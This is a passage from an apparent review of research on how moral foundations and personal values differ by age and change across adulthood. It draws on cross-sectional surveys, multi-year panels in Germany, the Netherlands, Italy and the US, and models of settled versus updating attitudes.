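| Authority | .06 | .07 | .29 | .12 | .23 | .17 |
| Purity | .07 | .13 | .29 | .09 | .21 | .07 |

The first three columns come from the original questionnaire and the last three from the MFQ-2. In most of the surveys, the binding foundations rise more steeply with age than care does. Uppsala University's *People’s moral compass is reflected in general elections* (2026) describes another Swedish survey in which people over fifty leaned towards the binding foundations.

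The relationship may not be a straight line. Castilla-Estévez and Blázquez-Rincón found that the correlations varied with the average age of the sample, as they would if scores rose faster at some ages than at others. They call for research on this, because a rise in one part of adulthood and a fall in another can cancel out in a single correlation.

### The 2026 study of Britons and Americans

The last two columns of the table come from Zakharin and Bates, who gave the MFQ-2 to 1,659 people in the UK and 830 in the US. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. The average age was about 41 in the British sample and 39 in the American one. Zakharin and Bates count proportionality as a binding foundation, alongside loyalty, authority and purity.

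Older adults had higher overall binding scores in both the US and the UK. An age difference of one standard deviation, about 15 years in the US sample, corresponded to a binding score that was on average .26 standard deviations higher in the US and .14 higher in the UK. Loyalty and authority rose with age in both countries. Purity also rose in both, but three times as steeply in the US, and proportionality rose only in the US. Equality fell with age in both countries, and care was not significantly related to age in either.

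The researchers calculate from these results that an 80-year-old would score 0.78 standard deviations higher on the binding foundations than an 18-year-old. If scores follow a bell curve, the average 80-year-old would score higher than about 78 percent of 18-year-olds.

That figure combines two countries with different effects, which imply a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations in the US and 0.6 in the UK. It also assumes that the trend stays linear up to age 80. That is nearly three standard deviations above the average age in both samples, so few participants can have been that old. Between 25 and 65, where there is much more data, the same effects imply a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations in the US and 0.4 in the UK.

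### Why fairness changed direction

On the original questionnaire, older people cared slightly more about fairness. On the MFQ-2, they cared less about equality and, at least in the US, more about proportionality. These differences partly cancel on a single fairness scale, and which age group scores higher depends on the scale's items.

Zakharin and Bates take the opposite signs as support for splitting fairness in two. The questionnaire's developers had found the same pattern in a separate sample of 1,410 people, most of them American.

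But mixing the two concerns can't fully explain why the old scale rose with age. The same 1,410 people also took the original questionnaire, and their old fairness scores correlated at .33 with equality and at .20 with proportionality. Equality falls with age by more than proportionality rises, so a blend weighted towards equality should have fallen slightly. The old fairness scores correlated even more strongly with the new care scale (.45), so the old items may have picked up a broader concern for how people are treated. The original questionnaire also includes relevance ratings, which the MFQ-2 does not, and older people may tend to rate every moral consideration as more relevant. That would raise all five of the old scores a little.

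### Care near the ceiling, purity near the floor

Care averaged about 4 on the five-point scale in both countries, and the most common scores were close to the maximum. Purity averaged about 2.2, with the most common scores close to the minimum. When many answers fall near one end of a scale, the scale misses some of the differences between people. Someone who gives the top answer to every care item at 30 can't score higher at 60, even if she has come to care more, and someone who starts just below the top can show only a small increase, however large the real one is.

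The flat result for care could therefore mask some increase with age, but probably not a large one. The average was more than one standard deviation below the maximum, so most participants had room to score higher, and the small effects that appeared went in opposite directions in the two countries.

For purity, scores crowd at the bottom of the scale. A person who is indifferent to purity and one who finds the whole idea objectionable may both get the lowest score. If more younger than older adults score at the bottom, the true difference between the age groups is larger than the measured one.

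Zakharin and Bates also treat the crowding of scores as evidence that concern for care has risen in the population and concern for purity has fallen. Their data can't support this, because a single survey can't show whether scores have changed.

### What each age group believes about the other

People's beliefs about how morality differs with age are only partly right. In two experiments, *Adult Age, Moral Foundations, and Moral Stereotyping* (2026) randomly assigned participants to answer a moral foundations questionnaire as themselves, as they thought a typical younger adult would, or as they thought a typical older adult would. The first experiment compared a younger and an older group, and the second covered ages 19 to 85.

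Participants tended to expect older adults to care more than younger adults about loyalty, authority and purity, and much less about harm and fairness. The actual answers in the first experiment matched the expectation about loyalty, authority and purity. But older participants rated harm and fairness higher than younger participants did in both experiments, the opposite of what people expected. The MFQ-2 results give the expectation about harm and fairness some support for equality but none for care.

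Older adults predicted the answers of younger adults more accurately than younger adults predicted theirs, possibly because older adults remember being young, although that was several decades ago.

*Older people are perceived as more moral than younger people* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes research by Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, who found that people across seven countries saw older people as more moral in general. People may therefore think of older people as more moral overall but less compassionate.

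False beliefs of this kind could make generations seem further apart than they are. Zakharin and Bates suggest that the gap of 0.78 standard deviations gives a quantitative basis for today's culture wars between generations. But the scores still overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen 18-year-old would have a higher binding score than a randomly chosen 80-year-old about three times in ten.

### Growing older or being born earlier

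Zakharin and Bates are inconsistent about whether the gap between young and old comes from ageing or is a cohort effect. In their discussion, they write that the age differences suggest a mechanism for the "well-documented conservative shift associated with aging", and that experience may teach people to value authority and tradition. In their limitations, they write that the differences are between people and aren't evidence that anyone changed. Each participant answered only once, so the study supports just the more cautious statement.

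The claim that people's moral outlook is stable over the lifespan has the same weakness. Suppose that everyone's concern for loyalty rises by 0.01 standard deviations a year, and that each successive birth year starts 0.01 higher. A survey would find no difference between young and old, even though every adult's concern for loyalty was rising.

In *Generational Change?* (2019), Friesen compared college students with their own parents and grandparents. The older generations scored higher on every foundation, especially authority and purity. Relatives often share a religion, a region and a social background, so differences in these are less likely to explain the gap than they would be among strangers. But the comparison can't separate the effects of ageing from those of generation. Friesen's follow-up survey suggested that people's scores may not be stable even over short periods. That agrees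 with the low retest correlation among the Australian twins, though short-term instability need not mean lasting change.

One argument that ageing causes the gap between younger and older adults is that adults take on roles that make order and loyalty more useful to them. *Examining the Relationship Between Marital (and Parental) Status and Moral Foundations* (Castilla-Estévez, 2024) pooled 27 samples on marital status (38,044 people) and 12 on parenthood (24,521 people), and argues that people with partners or children score higher on the binding foundations. This fits the role explanation, but people who already value tradition may be more likely to marry and have children. Parents are also older on average than people without children, so some of the link may reflect the same age gap.

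If the gap is a cohort effect, generations should answer differently because the culture changed between their childhoods. *Twentieth century morality* tracked how often moral words appeared in books from 1900 to 2007. Words about group loyalty became steadily more common over the century, and words about harm rose steeply from about 1980. If people simply absorb the values of the culture they grow up in, younger adults should care more about both. Surveys find that older adults score higher on loyalty and that care scores barely differ, so the word counts don't support this simple version of the cohort account. However, word counts are a crude guide to what children absorb, since writers might mention loyalty more because they think it is disappearing.

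The contrast between the two countries in the 2026 study is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Zakharin and Bates expect ageing and social change to work similarly in the US and the UK, yet the age effect on purity was three times as large among Americans. Most of the MFQ-2's purity items concern sexual norms with a religious basis, such as remaining a virgin until marriage. Generations could plausibly differ on such questions because of when they grew up, and differ more in one country than in another. But the participants were volunteers on an online platform, and the older Americans who sign up for it may differ from the older Britons who do.

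Researchers could learn much more from a fairly small panel study. If ageing explained the whole gap of 0.78 standard deviations, people's average binding score would rise by about 0.13 standard deviations in ten years, whereas if generational differences explained all of it, the average would not change. Assuming a correlation of .6 between the two measurements, a study that kept about 400 people for ten years would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, although researchers would still have to rule out a society-wide change. Over two years, roughly the interval in the Australian twin study, the expected rise would be only about 0.025 standard deviations, far too small for a study of that size to detect.

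Most of the evidence on adults' basic values also comes from surveys that question people once, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, but a few studies have followed the same adults for more than a decade.

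## Basic values followed over years and decades

People's values still change considerably in the last years of school. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, followed 465 high-school students, three quarters of them boys, from age 15 to 18. The students completed a revised Schwartz questionnaire, which divides his ten values into 19 narrower ones, four times. Correlations between scores three years apart ranged from .30 for freedom to choose one's own actions to .56 for obeying rules. Power over other people and care for nature became more important relative to the other values, while benevolence, stimulation, hedonism and concern for one's public image became less important.

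Values look much steadier in the twenties. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 young Italians at about ages 20, 24 and 28. Correlations between earlier and later scores on the ten values averaged .69 over the first four years and .77 over the next four.

A correlation of .77 may be close to the highest the questions can produce. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* cites an average correlation of .75 for people who answered questions about Schwartz's values twice within six weeks. The comparison is rough because those people were not the Italians in this study, but the Italians' rank order seems to have changed little more in the four years up to age 28 than it would have in six weeks.

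That supports the idea that values settle in the twenties, but only in the sense of rank order, because the group's averages were still changing. Conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important to the Italians, achievement became less important, and openness to change held steady.

### Adults followed for three to nine years

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years. The participants' value priorities were highly stable, except for women's conservation values, which were most stable at about age 50 and less stable after that. Older participants cared more than younger ones about self-transcendence and conservation, and less about self-enhancement and openness to change.

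Researchers have since given conflicting accounts of how the New Zealanders themselves changed. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, report a rise in self-transcendence and conservation, which matches the gap between older and younger participants. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that individuals' ratings fell in all four of Schwartz's larger groupings. Because priorities are relative, a fall in all four is more likely to reflect lower ratings overall than a change in priorities.

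In *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019) studied values closer to morality, which concern how far people put their own interests ahead of the community's. They gave eight scales to 864 Americans aged 18 to 63 in four yearly surveys. Correlations between scores three years apart ranged from .54 for a form of individualism that stresses being independent and unique to .75 for materialism. Personality traits in the same people were slightly more stable, at .68 to .84.

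Average scores moved slowly away from self-interest. On a scale from 0 to 100, pure self-interest fell by 0.26 points a year, materialism by 0.24 and competitive individualism by 0.31, while enjoyment of close, equal relationships rose by 0.28. At that rate, pure self-interest would fall by 0.19 standard deviations in a decade and would take about 52 years to fall by one full standard deviation.

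But this estimate depends heavily on comparing people of different ages, because the model plots scores against age, and participants' ages spanned 45 years while each person took part for only about three. The first survey alone gives nearly the same rate. Age and self-interest correlated at −.18, and the standard deviation of age was 10.5 years, which works out to a decline of 0.17 standard deviations a decade. Part of the apparent decline could therefore be a cohort effect.

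*Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) followed adults for nine years from an average age of 45. It found no trend in average scores and concluded that values are stable in midlife. But the correlations over time were only .13 to .23. These differ significantly from zero, but that is a very weak test of stability. Measurement error could reduce a true correlation of .90 to .23 only if the questions had a reliability of about .26, far below the usual standard. The correlations may understate stability if the statistical model had already removed each person's usual level, because they would then describe only deviations from that level. Without knowing whether it had, it is hard to count the study as evidence for fixed values.

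### Two German panels

Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed two much longer panels. In the first, 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers rated ten values six times between 1999 and 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. The second, drawn from a household survey of the general population, covers 7,833 people from western Germany born between 1966 and 1978. They rated the importance of various life goals between 1990 and 2016, as their average age rose from 21 to 45.

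| Change in average rating | Activists (scale 0 to 8) | General population without higher education (scale 1 to 4) | General population with higher education (scale 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.49 | +0.36 | +0.40 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.23 |
| Openness to change | 0.00 | −0.43 | −0.43 |

The activists' conservation values rose by about 0.4 standard deviations over 18 years. Their openness to change fell by 0.18 points in the first ten years and then recovered fully, so a study that ended then would have recorded a decline. In the general population, openness fell by about 0.7 standard deviations. Most of the change in that group happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, and values had largely levelled off by the late forties, which suggests that a person's values are not yet settled at 25.

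However, the two panels measured slightly different things. The activists' conservation questions covered social order, politeness and respect for tradition, while those in the household survey covered a happy relationship and having children. Many people start families between 21 and 45, so some of the rise may simply show that parents care about having children. Smallenbroek and colleagues compared both sets of questions with Schwartz's own in a separate sample of 1,027 Germans. Both broadly fitted his circle, but the family questions lay closest to a question about modesty.

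Steady personal trends explained only about 3 to 5.5 percent of the variation in the activists' ratings. The researchers also cite as evidence of change that some 45 percent of the variation lay within individuals, not between them. The smaller figure is a much better guide to lasting change, because variation within a person also includes careless answers and passing moods.

Each panel also followed a single generation, so its data cannot separate ageing from period effects. For example, most participants were in their thirties during the 2008 financial crisis, and the researchers suspect that economic insecurity made novelty and independence harder to pursue.

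### One Dutch panel, two analyses

A Dutch internet panel covers several generations. It recruits from the national population register and provides a computer to households without one. Leijen and colleagues used the 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 in 2008, who completed all seven surveys of values over the next twelve years. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* covers eleven years of the same panel but includes people who missed surveys, so it has a larger sample of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70.

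| Value | Complete participants, 12 years | Larger sample, average change per year in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Rose, most among the youngest | +0.021 |
| Benevolence | Rose among the youngest | No significant change |
| Self-direction | Rose, except among the oldest | No significant change |
| Stimulation | Fell, except among the oldest | −0.015 |
| Hedonism | No change | +0.008 |
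| Achievement | No change | −0.015 |
| Conformity | No change | No significant change |
| Security | Rose, except among the oldest | Not measured |
| Power | Fell, most among the youngest | Not measured |

Some of the disagreements arise because the two teams sorted the same answers into different values. Leijen and colleagues counted social recognition as part of power, while the other team counted it as part of achievement. The fall in power in one column and the fall in achievement in the other may therefore be partly the same change. One analysis also puts "freedom" under self-direction, while the other puts it under universalism.

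In both analyses, young adults changed fastest. For women without higher education, Leijen and colleagues' model implies that stimulation fell by about 0.55 points on a seven-point scale over twelve years among Millennials, who were 21 on average at the start, but by only 0.17 points among Baby-boomers, who were 54. The Millennial figure is based on just 106 people, but change slowed similarly with age in the larger sample. In that sample, benevolence and conformity rose among younger adults but fell among older ones, although researchers usually assume that such social values keep gaining importance in later life.

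Hedonism is the clearest example of a cohort effect. In surveys that question people only once, older people care less about pleasure, and Schwartz proposed that hedonism declines with age. In the Dutch panel, each older generation cared less about it than the one after, but no generation came to care less about it over time. In the larger sample, hedonism rose slightly.

The two teams nevertheless draw opposite conclusions about values in general. Leijen and colleagues attribute differences among adults mainly to generation, though they see some change in young adults. The other team found few cohort differences except in hedonism and concludes that values keep changing into late adulthood. More complete data on each age group would help, because eleven or twelve years cover only a short part of each generation's adult life.

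### When people's rank order settles

The next table compares correlations from the panels. Where it gives a range, the figures are the lowest and highest for different values.

| Participants | Age | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school students | 15 to 18 | 3 years | .30 to .56 |
| Young Italians | 20 to 24 | 4 years | .69 on average |
| Young Italians | 24 to 28 | 4 years | .77 on average |
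| German general population | 21 to 23 | 2 years | .35 to .55 |
| German general population | 42 to 46 | 4 years | .56 to .72 |
| German activists | 28 to 32 | 3.5 years | .55 to .69 |
| German activists | 42 to 46 | 3.5 years | .48 to .67 |
| Americans | 18 to 63 at the start | 3 years | .54 to .75 |
| Dutch adults | 16 to 84 at the start | 12 years | .38 to .48 |

In the German general population, values were more stable in the forties than in the early twenties, even though the later measurements were twice as far apart. Among the activists, rank order became steadier with age on openness but less steady on conservation. Thalmayer and colleagues compared Americans in their twenties, thirties, forties and fifties, and found that stability rose consistently from decade to decade on only two of the eight scales. Among the Dutch, the twelve-year correlation averaged .34 for Millennials, .47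 for Baby-boomers and .40 for the oldest generation. So rank order probably becomes steadier during the twenties, but there is no clear age at which it stops changing.

The Dutch figures look low partly because the questions measure values imprecisely. The correlation averaged .44 over twelve years, but it was only .53 after one year. If nobody's true position had changed in that first year, the questions would have a reliability of .53, and the true twelve-year correlation would be .44 ÷ .53, or about .83. Some people presumably did change within the year, so .83 is an upper limit. Correcting instead with the scales' internal consistency, which averages .69 for the seven values with more than one question, gives about .65. Even at .65, people who stood out for their concern for security in 2008 mostly still did in 2020.

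### Slow drift with a steady rank order

These correlations can stay steady while the averages change, because a change that everyone shares doesn't affect rank order. In the long panel studies, the averages that changed mostly did so by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations per decade, which is small compared with the differences between people.

Rank order changes only to the extent that people's values change at different rates. Thalmayer and colleagues could not detect such differences in their American sample, though three years is a short time. The German activists did change at different rates over 18 years. Their conservation scores rose by about 0.11 points every four years on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 between individuals. If those rates follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the activists were coming to care less about order and tradition.

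In most of the long panels, conservation and self-transcendence gained importance in early and middle adulthood. Results for other values were less consistent. Power rose among the young Italians and fell among the young Dutch, and openness to change took a different course in almost every sample.

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer, 2019) helps show whether these panels are typical. It systematically reviewed studies that had measured Schwartz's values at least twice in the same adults, covering 19 publications and 25 samples. Rank-order stability was moderate to high, even when people went through major transitions. Average changes were small and rarely matched either the theory's predictions or the differences between age groups in single surveys. The stability in these panels therefore looks typical, but the pattern of adults becoming steadily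 more social and more traditional does not. However, the review was published before the longest panels, and a drift of 0.2 standard deviations a decade would be hard to see in studies lasting a year or two.

### How well people keep their own order of values

Profile stability tends to look high because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings usually agree to some extent. In their adolescent study, Vecchione and colleagues therefore measured stability both with and without this shared pattern. The average correlation between a student's earlier and later profiles was .66, but it fell to .45 for the ways the student differed from the typical student.

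The profile correlations available for adults include the part of the profile that everyone shares. Among the young Italians, three quarters had a correlation above .45 over the first four years and above .61 over the next four. Among the Dutch, three quarters had a correlation above .47 over twelve years. The Dutch average was .61 overall, with .48 for Millennials, .56 for Generation X, .64 for Baby-boomers and .62 for the oldest generation. Most adults therefore keep a similar order of values over a decade, but the order is least stable in those who are about 20 at the start.

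Individual correlations varied widely around the averages. One Dutch participant's was −.97, an almost exact reversal of their earlier ranking. That person more likely misread the scale than completely changed their values. A few such cases pull the average down, and the median correlation was .70.

### Who stays in a panel

People who keep answering a survey for twelve years may be unusually consistent in other ways too. The 1,599 Dutch participants were only 24 percent of the 6,700 who answered the values questions in 2008. On average, they were almost four years older than the original group and slightly better educated. The team behind the larger analysis also suspects that people with strong social values are more willing to stay. If older people and more consistent people are more likely to stay, the panel will make the values of adults in general look more stable than they are.

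The German activists are a more extreme case. In 1985 researchers distributed questionnaires to children and adolescents through teachers, activists and personal networks, because the Berlin authorities had barred them from sampling in schools. They received 3,499 completed questionnaires, but only 1,492 participants left an address, and the analysis of values covers 242. People who volunteer for decades in a study connected with the peace movement may well be more committed to their values than most.

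However, such a sample can also make values look less stable. Almost all the activists valued self-transcendence highly, with an average score of 6.2 out of 8 in 1999. When people differ little in their true values, random error makes up a larger share of the differences in their scores and lowers the correlation, so it is unclear whether the activists' correlations are too high or too low for Germans in general. The household survey is more representative because it regularly adds new participants, but this also means that the averages for 1990 and 2016 largely describe different people of the same generation. Most people in the analysis took part either only up to 2008 or only from 2010.

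Dropout seems less harmful in Thalmayer and colleagues' American sample. About a third had left by the fourth survey, and of the characteristics measured at the start, only openness to experience predicted who stayed, and only weakly. But dropout could still be related to how people changed later. For instance, if people tend to skip a survey when they have just become much more selfish, the study will miss that change.

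### What people expect of their own values

People expect their values to change less than they remember them changing. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a popular television show and asked them to rate the importance of ten of Schwartz's values. One group gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the other gave the ratings they expected to give in ten years' time. The researchers then compared the change that people of a given age predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' forecasts with 40-year-olds' memories of the same decade of life.

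At every age, people predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered over the past ten. The gap narrowed with age but remained among participants over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to think they have finally become the person they will be for the rest of their lives.

The study compares people's forecasts with their memories, which does not by itself show that the forecasts are an illusion. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, a commentary for the British Psychological Society, objects that people may misremember how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection for personality. They used a separate survey of 3,808 American adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was .52, almost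 the same as the .51 between present and remembered personalities, while the agreement between present and predicted personalities was .65. They inferred that people remembered their past personalities fairly accurately but predicted too little change.

That check is weaker than it looks, because two tests taken a decade apart contain more random error than two ratings made in one sitting. If error made up 20 percent of the variation in the test scores, the corrected agreement would be .52 ÷ .80, or .65, which is what people predicted. The researchers also made no such comparison for values.

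Jarrett also discusses an objection about the direction of change. Suppose a woman is sure that the importance she gives to security will change by one point in ten years, but doesn't know whether it will rise or fall. Her best guess is her present rating, so the study would record her as expecting no change. Ten years later she would remember a change of one point, and her sensible forecast would look like an illusion. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this objection by asking another 1,163 people only how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the gap remained. They did not repeat that test for values either. To test this properly, researchers would ask people to forecast their values and then question them again ten years later.

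## What changes adult values and whether the change lasts

Adults' values drift slowly, at different rates and sometimes in different directions. Most of the German activists came to care more about order and tradition, but some came to care less. Researchers have studied whether new careers, migration, economic crises and terror attacks change people's values, and have tried to change them in experiments. They disagree about whether a changed answer means that a person has adopted a new outlook or strayed briefly from an old one.

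### How a change in one value affects the others

Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, tested whether people's values change in the pattern of Schwartz's circle, so that someone who comes to care more about one value also comes to care slightly more about its neighbours and less about the values opposite. The researchers surveyed four groups twice: 811 adolescents at schools in and around Germany (nine months apart), 129 British students (a year apart), 119 British students (three months apart) and 135 Australian adults with an average age of 39 (two years apart).

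The researchers subtracted each person's first score on every value from the second and examined which differences went together. The pattern was close to the circle of values in all four groups, with some exceptions. For example, over three months, students who came to care more about excitement tended to care less about pleasure, although the two values are neighbours on the circle.

Bardi and colleagues attribute the pattern to conflicts between opposing values. An employee who has come to care more about both conformity and self-direction will feel torn whenever a manager asks for something objectionable. One such conflict may change nothing, but after many, the employee is likely to give up one of the two values.

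The scoring method could create part of the pattern. Three of the four studies scored each value relative to the person's other values, so a rise in one had to be offset by falls elsewhere, but that doesn't explain why the falls came mainly on the opposite side of the circle. A bigger problem is that each group answered only twice. Schwartz's circle also appears in answers from a single day, so a passing mood that raised someone's rating of conformity would probably also raise security and lower self-direction. The circular pattern therefore doesn't show that the changes lasted.

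If conflict between values drives change, people whose values conflict more should change more. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) found this in 13 samples totalling 7,126 children and adolescents. Those who gave opposed values similar importance, or neighbouring values very different importance, changed more afterwards. Careless answers could explain some of this, because a child who ticks boxes at random in the first survey will seem conflicted at first and changed later. The researchers studied young people because adults' values change little, so it is unclear whether the same holds for adults.

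In *The Dual Route to Value Change* (2011), Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin describe two ways values can change. On the automatic route, a person's surroundings repeatedly bring a value to mind and reward it, and it becomes more important to them without deliberate thought. A recruit to a strict workplace may come to value order more in this way. On the effortful route, the person consciously reconsiders a value, perhaps after hearing a good argument or noticing that they don't live up to it. Many causes can work by either route. For example, someone who moves abroad may absorb local priorities without noticing, or may think hard about which to adopt.

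Bardi and Goodwin count any change in a person's questionnaire scores as value change, so by their definition an experiment can change values even if its effect is gone within a week. Finding out whether adults keep the values of their twenties requires a stricter definition, as well as knowing how long each study followed its participants.

### Life events

At the second survey, the Australian adults reported which of 33 major events had happened to them in the previous two years. The researchers gave each event a score, from 20 points for a change of school to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher totals had changed their values more, but the correlation was only .25, so events accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how much people changed. Older people changed slightly less (the correlation between age and value change was −.15).

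Bardi and colleagues conclude that life events matter more than age, but with about 125 people in the analysis, the difference between two such weak effects could easily be due to chance. Of the eleven values they tested, events predicted change only in tradition, which rose in some people and fell in others. With eleven tests, there is roughly a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold for significance by luck.

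Even if the link is real, a list of events is little help in predicting which way someone will change. A bereavement might make one person more devout and lead another to abandon religion, and averages would hide both changes. *Do core motives differ from broad personality trait dimensions in their changeability*, a much larger study of related characteristics, followed 3,150 people aged 14 to 91 over three surveys, using both their own answers and reports from people who knew them. Core motives, such as growth and self-protection, were about as changeable as broad personality traits.

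### Chosen careers, courses and countries

People choose many of the changes in their lives, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. If police officers value security more than artists do, police work may have taught them to (socialization), or people who already valued security may have joined the police (selection). Researchers can tell these explanations apart by measuring people's values when they start the job and again later.

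*Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions* (Bardi and colleagues, 2014) followed new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new setting early on, as expected if people choose settings that fit their values. Socialization, in which the setting changes people's values, was clearest among the migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways. The psychology and business students served as a comparison for each other, because the same change in both groups could not have come from their subjects.

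*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Broćić and Miles of how education affects moral beliefs. The largest effect they estimated was that graduate degrees in the humanities, arts and social sciences shifted people's moral relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with people who had no college degree. Moral relativism is a belief about morality, not one of Schwartz's values, but the result suggests that even years of advanced study have modest effects.

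Migration changes much more of a person's life at once. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo surveyed people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. *Personal values before and after migration* (2011) reports that universalism and security became more important to the migrants after the move, while power and achievement became less important. The researchers followed the migrants until about two years after the move, and *Rebound effect in personal values* (2013) reports that their values had shifted back towards their earlier levels. The main comparison was between the migrants' own earlier and later answers, so events that affected everyone in those years could also have contributed to the changes.

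### Economic crisis, pandemic and terror attacks

A comparison group is harder to find for an event that affects a whole society. *Changes in Young Europeans' Values During the Global Financial Crisis* (Sortheix et al., 2019) used surveys from 16 European countries between 2002 and 2014. After the 2008 crisis, people aged 16 to 35 gave more importance to security, tradition and benevolence than people of that age had before it, and less to hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Power became more important in countries that spent little on welfare and less important in those that spent a lot, which makes it more likely that economic insecurity played a part. But each survey questioned different people, so the before-and-after differences could be cohort effects.

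*Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel et al., 2022) used repeated surveys of Australian adults, begun before the pandemic, and found that conservation values became more important during 2020 and openness to change less important. In another study, Americans' average scores on the moral foundations barely changed in the first weeks of the pandemic. These findings are compatible, because people can worry more about safety without changing their views on loyalty or purity. The Australian surveys also covered more of the year. Neither study had a comparison group that escaped the pandemic, but the earlier Australian surveys show how values ordinarily changed in the same population.

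Bardi and colleagues describe a study by Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova in which security values rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then returned to their earlier level. The study compared different groups surveyed before and after the attacks, rather than following the same people over time. Bardi and colleagues interpret the return as a sign that people adapt their values to circumstances, because people had no reason to keep the new priority once the danger seemed to pass. But people may instead have a settled level of concern for security that they return to whatever happens. Researchers would need to study a danger that lasts many years to tell these explanations apart.

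### Experiments that try to raise a value

Experiments deal with the problem of comparison groups best because researchers can assign people at random. Milton Rokeach proposed that people change their values when they notice an inconsistency in themselves. In the late 1960s, he showed American students that they and their classmates tended to rank freedom well above equality, and suggested that such people cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. These students came to value equality more than a control group did, and the difference remained 15 to 17 months later. More of them also responded to an invitation to join a civil rights organisation, which makes it less likely that they had only learned which answers the researchers approved of.

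Arieli, Grant and Sagiv used a gentler method in *Convincing yourself to care about others* (2014). In three experiments with 142 students in total, one group spent about half an hour on exercises about the importance of helping others, while a control group did similar exercises about being flexible. The first group came to value benevolence more. In one experiment they were also more willing to volunteer, and in another the increase lasted at least four weeks.

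Value changes produced in the laboratory also follow Schwartz's circle. Maio and colleagues found that when an experiment designed to change only one value succeeded, related values moved in the same direction on average and opposed ones moved in the opposite direction. This supports the idea that values influence one another.

The experiments show that adults' values can change and stay changed for weeks or even a year. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary life, where nobody arranges the exercises and other influences may push the opposite way. Most participants were also students, who are at an age when values are less settled than later in life.

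### Settled dispositions and active updating

In 1972 more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that a major national survey dropped the question. Either many adults had changed their minds, or new generations had replaced old ones. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) developed a test to show which process is more common and applied it to "personal culture", which includes attitudes, values and habits.

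The test compares two models of how people answer the same question over the years. In the settled dispositions model, each adult has a fixed baseline. News or a bad day may move an answer away from it, but the effect doesn't last. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one and adds whatever has happened since, so changes carry forward:

settled dispositions: answer now = fixed baseline + temporary influences

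active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

Researchers need at least three surveys, or waves, to distinguish the models. Suppose a woman strongly agrees with a statement in wave 1 and only slightly agrees in wave 2. If she has a fixed baseline, both answers are equally good clues to it, and the best guess for wave 3 lies halfway between them. If she has updated, her second answer already includes everything that matters from the first, so the best guess is that she will slightly agree again. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

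expected answer in wave 3 = α + φβ × (answer in wave 2) + (1 − φ)β × (answer in wave 1)

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. The important number is φ, the share of that prediction that comes from the wave 2 answer. It should be .5 if people have settled dispositions, because both earlier answers then count equally, and 1 if everyone updates and the answers contain no error.

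The correlations between the waves determine these weights. Suppose every pair of waves correlates at .70, so that answers four years apart agree as well as answers two years apart. With standardised scores, each earlier wave gets a weight of .70 ÷ 1.70, or about .41, and φ is .5. Suppose instead that neighbouring waves correlate at .80, and waves 1 and 3 at .64. Since .64 is .80 × .80, wave 1 is related to wave 3 only through wave 2, so wave 2 gets a weight of .80, wave 1 gets 0, and φ is 1.

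Like a rank-order correlation, φ is not affected by change that everyone shares, because the constant α accounts for it. A finding of settled dispositions is therefore compatible with the slow, shared rise in conservation values in many of the long panels.

### What Americans' answers show

Kiley and Vaisey analyzed 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The items included views on race, gender, abortion and public spending, as well as habits such as going to church. Three panels of respondents each took the survey three times between 2006 and 2014, about two years apart.

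The researchers found no evidence of updating for 75 items, about 40 percent, and only weak evidence for most of the rest, with φ usually between .5 and .6. One example is a question on whether abortion should be legal after rape, for which φ was .62, higher than for three quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched sides between the first two waves. If all 257 had been varying around a fixed baseline, about 129 should have given the same answer in wave 3 as in wave 2, but 147 did. The researchers infer that about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, had changed their views lastingly.

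The true number is probably about twice that, because some of the people who changed lastingly would have kept their new answer by chance and are already counted among the 129. If everyone who changed lastingly kept the new answer and half of the others did, then about 37 people changed lastingly, or 1.6 percent of the sample. This is a small share for two years, but it could add up over a working life if different people changed each time.

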